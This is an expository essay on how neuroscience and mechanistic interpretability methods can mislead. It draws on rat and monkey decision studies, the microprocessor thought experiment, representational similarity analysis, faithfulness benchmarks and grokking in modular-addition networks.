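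The third mechanism, however, separates the contexts as soon as a pulse arrives, while the other two take time. To measure this, the researchers trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of rapid clicks, each high or low in pitch and coming from the left or right. In some blocks of trials the rats had to report which side had produced more clicks, and in others which pitch had been more common. Because the computer had recorded the time of every click, the researchers could estimate the average effect of a single click on the brain. They recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats.

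The rats all did the task well, but the timing varied a great deal between them. Even within a single rat, the timing for location had no visible relation to the timing for pitch.

These differences should also affect behaviour. If a rat's brain takes time to separate relevant from irrelevant clicks, a click just before the decision should have nearly the same influence in both contexts. If the separation is immediate, the influence of late clicks should depend on context as much as that of early clicks. The researchers measured the neural timing from clicks in the first half of each sound and the behavioural effect from clicks in the second half. The two were correlated as predicted, with a coefficient of magnitude 0.73. The sample was only seven rats, but the theory correctly predicted a link between two measurements that could easily have been unrelated.

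The results don't show which rats changed their selection vectors. The first two mechanisms in the table have the same timing along the choice direction, and Pagan and colleagues could not tell them apart in the recordings. They kept the line of stable states and the rule s · i from the 2013 account and used both to make a successful prediction. The rat results cast doubt on the idea that one mechanism explains how every animal does the task. Many internal arrangements can perform it, just as many can produce the crab's stomach rhythm.

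The monkeys' recordings do not settle the question either. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models directly to the 2013 data. Models in which only the recurrent dynamics changed with context fitted about as well as models in which only the inputs changed, and both fitted much better than a model in which neither could change. The changes in the inputs were subtle enough that the earlier analysis could have missed them. The best models needed 13 to 18 dimensions, many more than the four that describe the task.

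### A small circuit behind the mixtures

The 2013 account describes how activity moves but does not say which connections make it move that way. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, looked for a small circuit that could generate the mixed activity of a large population. In their model,

y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(wx + vu)

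Here y is the activity of all the recorded neurons and x is the activity of just eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The matrix Q spreads the nodes' activity across the neurons, w holds the connections between nodes, v holds the connections from the inputs u, and f sets negative values to zero. The fitting procedure adjusts Q, w and v until the small circuit reproduces the recorded activity and performs the task.

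Langdon and Engel first applied the model to 50-unit recurrent networks they had trained on the dots task. In the circuit they found, each context node inhibits the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. When motion is relevant, the motion-context node suppresses the colour nodes, which then have little effect on the choice. Theorists had proposed similar hand-designed circuits long before.

To test the result, they weakened the inhibition of the colour nodes in the small circuit, which made colour affect judgements of motion. They then translated this change into small changes across the full network's connections, and its judgements went wrong in the same way. They also trained 200 networks from different starting weights. These fell into three groups with somewhat different circuits, but all suppressed the irrelevant feature.

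When Langdon and Engel fitted the same model to the monkeys' recordings, they found suppression where Mante and colleagues had found very little. Most of it disappeared when they removed the connections between the model's nodes and fitted it again. The recordings therefore contain some patterns in which the irrelevant feature is strong and others in which it is weak, and the method of analysis determines which patterns researchers see.

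Both can be true if, for example, one neuron always carries information about the motion but has no influence on the choice, while another drives the choice but carries that information only when motion is relevant to the choice. A decoder trained to recover the motion on every trial would rely on the first neuron, so it would look as if nothing suppresses motion. Langdon and Engel demonstrated the equivalent in a trained network. Stimulating the network along the direction a decoder had found for motion barely changed its choices, while equally strong stimulation along the small circuit's motion direction clearly shifted them.

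Nobody has done this experiment in the monkeys, so the best evidence comes from their mistakes. On trials where motion and colour pointed to different targets, the irrelevant feature was less suppressed when the monkey chose wrongly, as expected if suppression normally prevents such errors. But this is a correlation, and the eight-node model accounted for only 11% of the variation in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's. The agreement among the 200 networks is also weaker evidence about brains than it seems, because Pagan and colleagues found that training produces only some of the possible solutions.

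Langdon and Engel also found the selection vector in their own networks, and regard it as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. If they are right, the 2013 account of how activity moves around the line could still be correct, but its claim that the irrelevant feature reaches the decision almost unsuppressed needs revising. This would not bring back the idea of early selection, because the suppression they describe can happen inside the prefrontal cortex.

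### A choice spread over the brain

All these studies recorded from the frontal cortex. The International Brain Laboratory set out to record from almost everywhere in the brain during one task. The collaboration was founded to develop "a unified brain-wide theory of a complex behavior" (*An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*). Its mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel with their front paws to bring it to the centre. They earned water when they were right, which was on 81% of trials. The patch was more likely to appear on one side for a while, then on the other, and the mice learned to use this pattern to choose when the patch was faint or absent.

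*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The probes passed through 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units, some of which were clusters of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these from 201 areas.

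Signals about the side of the patch were the most limited. In the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared, only 0.5% of neurons responded differently to left and right once the researchers had controlled for the mouse's choice and expectations. The signal appeared in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, in the primary visual cortex after about 42, and in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120.

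Signals about the choice were more widespread. In the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons differed between left and right turns. These signals were strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum, and weaker across much of the cortex, the focus of most earlier studies of decisions. Once the mice were moving, the researchers could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 areas. They could also decode from nearly every area whether the mouse had just received a reward, probably in large part because it was licking.

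The visual signals appeared in an order that fits the known pathway from the eye, but the map does not show a route from there to the paws. Suppose a midbrain area and a cortical area both carry a signal of the choice. The midbrain might make the choice and send a copy to the cortex, or the cortex might make it and drive the midbrain. Both areas would carry the signal in either case, and if they are connected in loops, the difference in timing may be tiny. Silencing the cortex would stop the behaviour only in the second case. If each area could produce the choice alone, silencing either one would change nothing, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

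Meshulam and colleagues cite several studies in which silencing an area with decision-related activity had little effect on behaviour. In their own data, statistical measures mostly indicated that influence between areas ran in both directions. They write that they cannot determine from the recordings whether the different systems contribute in specific ways to forming and carrying out a decision.

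The map also combines recordings from 139 mice. Most sessions used two probes, so each covered only part of the brain. *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which tries to infer the activity of unrecorded areas, used 20 sessions, each with only three to seven of its eight chosen areas recorded at once. If mice differ from one another as much as the rats did, a route inferred from the combined data might not exist in any single mouse.

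### Is the population the right level?

One reply is that we should study the whole population of neurons rather than look for a route from one neuron to the next. Mante and colleagues argued that computations in the prefrontal cortex emerge from large populations and are best studied as dynamical systems, in which the state of the whole population evolves according to a rule. The line of stable states and the selection vector are properties of the population, not of any single neuron. Someone who knew both could tell which evidence would count toward the choice without knowing what any particular neuron was doing.

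The case for the population description is strong. It is short, it made sense of neurons that had seemed incomprehensible, and in Pagan and colleagues' work it predicted behaviour from neural activity. But it covers less than it may seem to. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that the activity accumulates evidence along a straight line only early in a decision, then begins to rotate. The extra dimensions in the linear models of Soldado-Magraner and colleagues must also do something, even if they only keep track of time.

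Langdon and Engel point out that knowing the fixed points of the dynamics does not reveal how they arise from the connections, so we cannot use them to predict the effect of altering those connections. Such predictions matter for treating an injury or finding out whether an area is necessary. A description of one area also cannot establish whether the line of stable states is where the decision forms or a copy of a decision formed elsewhere. The mouse map makes a copy a serious possibility.

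We also lack an explanation of the last stage, from the population's activity to the muscles. In the motor cortex, population activity rotates during reaching, and researchers still disagree about what the rotation does. They can record only a small fraction of the neurons involved, which far outnumber the muscles. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, avoided both problems by training a network with 512 recurrent units to control a robot arm with artificial muscles. The network's activity also rotated. When they sent only the strongest rotating pattern to the muscles, the arm moved roughly at right angles to the reach. They suggest that the rotation helps correct the arm's course, and report supporting evidence from recordings in primates. To repeat the experiment in a monkey, they would need to know how every pattern of activity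 in its motor cortex affects its muscles.

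## Testing the methods on systems that are already understood

We cannot check a conclusion about a monkey's prefrontal cortex against the right answer, because nobody knows it. Engineers know how the machines they design work, so in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip and compared the results with what electrical engineering students learn about it.

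### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had stripped the casing from several chips with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 main transistors, which are electronic switches. This gave Jonas and Kording a complete wiring diagram, or connectome. Because every transistor follows a simple known rule, they could also simulate the chip accurately enough to run real games. They treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of one animal, and could record from or damage any part of the simulated chip.

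The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each containing a few transistors. A successful method would have led towards an account like this.

An algorithm for finding cell types from the cells' connections sorted the transistors in one region of the processor into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Some of the groups did share a real role, such as holding a value between clock ticks, but neither the wiring diagram alone nor the list of groups showed how the processor works.

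The researchers lesioned one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture. They found 1,560 transistors that were each necessary for all three games, 200 for two, 186 for only one, and 1,565 for none. By the usual logic of lesion studies, the 186 would seem to be specialized for a single game, such as Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

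No transistor is specialised for a game. Every program runs on the same adders and registers, and programs differ in the numbers they send through them. Suppose damage makes an adder always carry a 1 into the fours column. It still gets 3 + 1 right, because 011 + 001 in binary does carry a 1 into that column. But it gives 7 for 2 + 1, because 010 + 001 should carry nothing. A game that needs only 3 + 1 while starting up will run, but one that needs 2 + 1 may crash. The lesion result would be accurate, but it would not help anyone predict how the same damage would affect a fourth game.

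Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a physiologist plots a neuron's response to light. A small number of transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five of these as examples, none of which has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if a dark title screen comes up while the program is loading data, the transistors used for loading will seem tuned to dark pixels.

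Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but the patterns of joint activity in a sample of 64 were very different from what independence predicts. Physiologists have found the same combination in brains, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But very simple parts can produce this combination. If a and b are each 0 or 1 at random and c is their exclusive-or, knowing one of the three gives no information about either of the others. Yet all three are never 1 together, which would happen one time in eight if they were independent.

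When the researchers averaged the activity within regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. They also tried Granger causality, which counts region X as influencing region Y if Y can be predicted better from the past of both regions than from Y's past alone. It correctly showed the registers affecting the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall. The researchers could tell which result was right only because they had a circuit diagram.

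Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the clock, the pulse that keeps the chip in step. Another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are essential, but the clock ticks in the same way whatever the chip is computing, so finding it reveals very little about how the chip computes.

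### Chips are designed and brains are not

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the 6502 chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably and have much redundancy, whereas the chip does the same thing every time. A small team designed the chip in a few years, but brains evolved, and they learn. Because of these differences, a method could fail on the chip and still work on a brain.

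The objection that a processor differs from a brain has some force for lesions, since nearly half of the chip's transistors are indispensable to every game, while hardly any single neuron in a mammal is indispensable to anything. Jonas and Kording agreed that generalising from processors requires care, but pointed out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of part, no randomness and far fewer parts than a mammal's brain, and they could record every part perfectly. The methods also misled them for reasons that are not specific to the chip's design. Brains also reuse the same parts for many behaviours, and a neuron's activity can also track a quantity that the neuron plays no part in computing.

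A better defence of the methods is that the test was narrow. The researchers used basic versions of them on three games that were only starting up, and they did not begin with a theory. They thought they would have done better had they known to search for an adder, which processors contain. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up their challenge with the circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fly is facing. It starts from the theory that the circuit is a ring attractor, in which a bump of activity settles at one point on a ring and marks the fly's heading. A search for connection strengths that would make the circuit work this way turned up some that mimic the real circuit's dynamics.

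### An easy answer and a hard one

Researchers can also meet the objection about design by testing the methods on a network whose weights were learned rather than designed, using a task with known correct answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave a network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained it to answer two questions at once. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1. The hard question was whether the number of 1s among four other inputs was odd, which extends exclusive-or from two inputs to four. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The trained network answered both questions perfectly on inputs that were not in its training data.

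The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity each answer explained. This share is 1 − E/V, where V is the total variance of the activity and E is the variance left over after the best linear prediction of the activity from the answer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

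A network can compute an easy answer and a hard answer equally well even when the easy one accounts for most of the variance in its hidden units. For example, if the two answers, e and h, are each +1 or −1 equally often, and two hidden units have activities 3e and h, their variances are 9 and 1. The easy answer then accounts for 90% of the total variance and the hard one for 10%, but an output unit can get either answer right every time from the sign of the corresponding hidden unit's activity.

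Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy answer almost at once, and its share of the activity keeps growing while they learn the hard one. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard question first. Much of the rest arises because a network can compute a hard answer in several ways, with intermediate steps that vary differently from the answer itself. Features that were rare in the training data also accounted for less of the variance. The bias is common, but some image networks used more of their activity to represent an object's shape than its colour, even though they learned colour first.

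Many methods treat the size of a signal as a measure of its importance. Principal component analysis, a common form of dimension reduction, finds the direction in which the activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In the two-unit example, the first component is the unit that carries 3e. In the trained network, a plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, but no visible trace of the answer to the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four components.

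This is a reason for caution about the dots task, where Mante and colleagues reduced the monkeys' recordings to the 12 patterns with the most variation. The researchers could have discarded a small signal that the monkeys needed. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a few active features, may have a similar bias, because their training also favours the strongest signals.

Regression here means predicting one system's activity from another's. In the two-unit example, a network that computes only e could predict 90% of the variance, although it carries no information about h. Judging a model of the brain by the variance it predicts, as researchers often do for the visual cortex, could therefore give a high score to a model that leaves out the hardest part of the computation.

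### When twins look like strangers

To compare two systems by regression, researchers have to relate the units of one to the units of the other. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presented a method that avoids this step. Researchers give both systems the same inputs. Within each system, they measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, and then they correlate the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that inputs that produce similar activity patterns in one system tend to produce similar patterns in the other.

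In the two-unit example, inputs that differ only in the easy answer are a squared distance of 36 apart, and inputs that differ only in the hard answer are 4 apart. Across all pairs of inputs, the squared distances correlate at 0.99 with those of a network that computes only e, and at −0.41 with those of a network that computes only h. Lampinen and colleagues show the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that had learned both tasks looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one.

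The comparison can go wrong even between networks that do the same task. The two hand-built networks for exclusive-or described earlier have different hidden units (OR and AND in network A, "a without b" and "b without a" in network B). The table gives the squared distances between hidden patterns within each network, and within a third network that only copies a and b.

| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B | Copying network |
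|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Networks A and B give identical outputs, but the correlation between their distances is −1, the lowest possible. Each has a correlation of 0 with the copying network. By this measure, network A is more similar to the copying network, which does something much easier, than to network B.

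Lampinen and colleagues found trained networks that behaved this way. Networks trained only on hard tasks resembled networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs more than they resembled others trained on the same hard tasks. A linear formula can turn any natural way of representing an easy answer into any other, but this is not true of a hard answer. For example, network A loses the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which network B keeps.

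Similarity can also change when every neuron's preferred direction shifts by the same amount. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four model neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at 0 and one at 90 activate different neurons, and the similarity of their activity patterns is 0. If every preference shifts by 45 degrees, the two stimuli activate one neuron in common, and the similarity rises to 0.5. A suitable readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

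These problems also affect attempts to choose between models. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced brain recordings with recordings from networks they knew, then checked whether the usual comparisons identified the right network. Success varied a good deal and depended partly on which images they used.

### Computing on encrypted signals

In all these examples, someone who knew about the hard answer could find it in the activity. Lampinen and colleagues show that this is not always possible. They use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

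A scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 is simple enough to show in miniature. Choose a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt the result, divide by 101 and look at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0. For example:

- 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714
- 1 could also become 1 + 10 + 404 = 415
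- 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 1,212 = 1,216

Adding two encrypted numbers computes their exclusive-or. The sum of 714 and 415 is 1,129, which leaves a remainder of 18. That is even, so the answer is 0, as it should be for two 1s. The sum of 714 and 1,216 leaves 11, which is odd, so the answer is 1. Multiplying encrypted numbers computes AND, and a computer can build any calculation on bits from these two operations and the constant 1. (The remainders grow with each step and have to stay below 101, so complete schemes include a way to shrink them again.)

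Anyone who recorded only the encrypted numbers would see random-looking values produce the right answers. Cryptographers choose secret numbers so large that no practical decoder should be able to recover the bits. Representational similarity analysis would also fail, because an encryption of 1 is no more similar to another encryption of 1 than to an encryption of 0.

Real networks appear to be very different from a system that computes on encrypted signals. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such computing is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that the need for efficiency favours simpler formats in brains and trained networks. A system also has to decrypt its signals before it can act on them. In the network with the easy and hard questions, the output units take a simple weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so a linear readout must be able to extract both answers from that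 layer.

Encrypted signals are also fragile. Changing 714 to 715 turns a 1 into a 0, and the noise in brains is much larger than that. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived how different kinds of noise affect the hidden activity of networks with two linear layers. Without noise, the hidden activity can be almost anything while the outputs stay correct. They chose weights that made a plot of this activity form the outline of an elephant. Requiring the network to cope with noisy inputs, or to do well on new data, did not rule out such arrangements.

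Noise in the weights disturbs some solutions more than others. For example, two weights in a row multiply a signal by 1 whether they are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. If each weight is too high by 0.01, the product is off by about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second. Braun and colleagues proved that in their linear networks, the solutions least disturbed by such noise all have the same similarities between activity patterns, and that the task determines those similarities. Synapses also fluctuate, so brains may be under similar pressure to use solutions that tolerate noise.

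The proof does not extend to networks with nonlinear units, so Braun and colleagues had to rely on simulations for those. The results were broadly similar, though they also made a network that recognises handwritten digits draw two elephants. A network that is far from encryption can still mislead researchers, as the easy and hard questions show.

### Interventions that separate hypotheses

The encrypted numbers are so fragile that adding 1 to 714 flips the bit it stands for. An experimenter who could make that change could learn what the bit does from the effect on the final, decrypted output, even if nobody could read the bit. Interventions can thus reveal the role of a signal that decoding misses.

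Interventions worked well on the network that answers two questions, one easy and one hard. Lampinen and colleagues pushed its hidden activity along the direction that separates the two easy answers, which flipped the easy answer for every input without changing any hard answers. Pushing along the direction for the hard answer flipped that answer with less force, and left the easy answers unchanged unless the push was extremely large. The signal for the hard answer therefore fully controlled half of the network's task, though it explains only a twentieth of the variance.

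But the researchers knew which answer to look for. If they had used principal component analysis to choose their targets, they would have confirmed that the easy direction matters and might never have tested the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend measuring a system's behaviour as completely as possible. Anyone who checked both outputs would notice that the easy direction leaves one unexplained, and would keep looking.

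An intervention is most informative when rival explanations predict different results. One explanation of a lesion's effect on the chip might be that the damaged transistor is for Donkey Kong, and another that it handles the carry into the fours column. A short program that computes 3 + 1 and then 2 + 1 would separate these explanations faster than running more games, because only the second predicts that the damaged chip will get the first sum wrong and the second right. Jonas and Kording say that their lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could have controlled the exact code the processor was running. Neuroscientists rarely have equivalent control, since almost any behaviour uses many kinds of computation at once.

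### Benchmarks with known mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now build networks with known mechanisms to test their methods on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can translate a simple program directly into weights, or they can train an ordinary network while forcing its internal states to follow a chosen program. The second method produces more realistic networks, and InterpBench, a collection of small test networks, includes some made this way.

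*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness, the score that guides much of this work, on ten InterpBench networks and on four language-model tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had traced. To measure a proposed circuit's faithfulness, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network with zeros, averages, or signals recorded while the network processed a different prompt. They then measure how closely the circuit's output still matches that of the whole network. A high score is supposed to mean that the circuit is the right one.

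The researchers altered the known circuits by swapping some parts for others, keeping the size the same. They then checked pairs of altered circuits to see whether the one with the higher score also agreed more often with the whole network's answers on new prompts. In the InterpBench networks, the worse circuit scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs when the scoring used replacement values from other prompts, and in 8.4% to 70.2% when it used zeros. In one network, scoring with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average.

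Replacing signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works. If a unit normally receives a signal between 5 and 6, replacing that signal with zero puts the unit in a state that never occurs in the intact network. The circuit that performs best under these conditions may not be the one the network uses. Geng and colleagues corrected 96 of 100 persistent errors by restoring some of the original signals, but they had selected those 100 cases, so the result does not show how many errors overall have this cause. Their standard of comparison also measures answers, and two circuits could produce equally good answers in different ways.

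The score was right more often than not when the replacements came from other prompts. But when circuits that four automatic search methods had found in the language models were compared in pairs, the worse circuit still scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. A better search method cannot correct this, because it might find the right circuit and then discard it for one with a higher score.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as InterpBench test whether a method can locate the right parts of a network, but not whether anyone can then work out what those parts do. On the chip, a method would pass by locating the adder, even if no one could tell that it adds. The paper introduces a benchmark for the second step, in which AI agents have to explain what the components of known circuits do.

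## A small network that adds, explained almost completely

Outside benchmarks such as InterpBench, nobody chooses a network's mechanism in advance, so researchers have to find it. One of the networks they have explained most completely is a small one that adds.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models. A transformer turns each item of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then combines the items through attention, which takes a weighted average of their contents, with weights that depend on the items themselves. In this network, the attention stage feeds 512 hidden units, and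 the output layer scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

### Numbers as angles

The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock. Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. The network represents each number from 0 to 112 as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

It uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, a whole number that sets the angle between consecutive numbers:

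w = 360° × k / 113

The hand makes exactly k full turns in 113 steps, so it is at the same angle after 150 steps as after 37.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention stage and hidden units combine these to give the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

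3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   which is 1 when c is correct and lower for every other answer.

At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to a number moves it about 44.6° around the circle. Leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. The second step gives −0.86 and −0.50, the cosine and sine of 210.3°. The number 37 is at that angle, so it scores 1.

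One circle is not enough, because 45 is only 3.2° away from 37 at this frequency and scores 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies and added up the scores. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 100 + 50, with each frequency weighted equally.

| Frequency | 37 | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
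| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The correct answer gets the full score on every circle. A wrong answer may come close on some circles but loses on others.

### Checking the account

If the network places numbers on circles, each entry in the embedding should rise and fall regularly as the number goes from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of the 56 frequencies were strong. Later stages of the network made significant use of five of them, and the weights from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues used these weights to combine the hidden units' activity, the results closely matched the cosines and sines of the total angle, which explained 93%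 to 98% of the variance.

To test whether the network depends on these quantities, the researchers removed frequencies from its scores. Removing any one of the five raised the error significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the error by 70%, so what the account leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

The account is less complete for individual hidden units. A simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the activity of 433 of the 512 units, but it fit the other 79 less well. Replacing the activity of the 433 units with the formula's values left the network's accuracy unchanged.

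### The late jump in accuracy

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%, but only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Because they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could see what happened before the jump. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the circular method gradually took over on the training pairs, although the error on unseen pairs hardly changed. The jump came when the network lost the memorised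 answers.

The main cause seems to be weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the researchers' networks never switched from memorisation to the circular method.

This explains a change that had looked abrupt from outside, but it did not let the researchers predict when the change would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a fuller account for two-layer networks, in which weight decay also removes the unneeded frequencies. However, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier work had not fully explained why training arrives at waves at all, since training need not find them just because a network can add with them. The paper looks for the reason in the statistics of the training data.

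### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found that similar networks seemed to use another one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to always give both numbers equal weight. Attention in such a network can't easily multiply cosines and sines, which the clock method requires. It can only average the two numbers' embeddings, which gives the point halfway between them.

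An ordinary clock face shows how the halfway point can reveal the sum. The numbers 3 and 5 are at 90° and 150°, and the point halfway between them is in the direction of 120°. The numbers 9 and 11 also add up to 8 on a clock, and their halfway point is at 300°, directly opposite. All the pairs that add up to 8 have halfway points on this one line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the point is on, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The score for answer c becomes

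|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor at the front is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their halfway point even though their sums differ. A network that uses the pizza method should therefore have trouble adding opposite numbers unless it also uses another circle on which those numbers are not opposite.

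To test this, Zhong and colleagues left each network with only one of its circles. The network with fixed attention got every answer wrong for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, while distance did not affect the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention. The fixed-attention network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. When the researchers varied the strength of attention and the size of the network, the networks switched sharply from one method to the other.

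In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in a complete pizza network's scores, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. The hidden units also carried weaker waves at twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together (on a clock face, 1 and 7 both move to 2), so these waves help with the pairs that the pizza method handles badly. The network therefore used a pizza mechanism but produced clock-like outputs, and comparing the formulas with the outputs alone would have led to the wrong choice.

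### One method or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is smaller than it looked. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all these networks to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities. The modulus here, 113, is prime, so it cannot be split into smaller factors like this, but each circle still narrows the possibilities approximately. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 favours 37 and its neighbours in steps of eight, such as 29 and 45, and frequency 35 then rules out those two. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks of several designs matched this.

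Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. In a clock network, the signals for one frequency should form a ring when they reach the hidden units, because only the total angle matters. In a pizza network, they should form a filled disc. The researchers examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each, and in both, a disc accounted for over 99% of the variance.

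If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about where the network multiplies, but not about the circles, the frequencies or the final scores. The disc alone is not conclusive, because a signal with little variance can still matter to the output, as the network with an easy and a hard question showed. The two published networks also failed differently when Zhong and colleagues left them with one circle, and a shared description has to explain that difference. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to a search procedure that programmers can implement in several ways. At that level the networks use one method, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the details that differ between them.

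### Many readings of the same network

Researchers disagreed about how networks do modular addition even though they could see every weight. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched networks trained on exclusive-or and found that none had exactly one explanation, which suggests that such disagreements could be common. No measure of simplicity singled out one explanation as the simplest.

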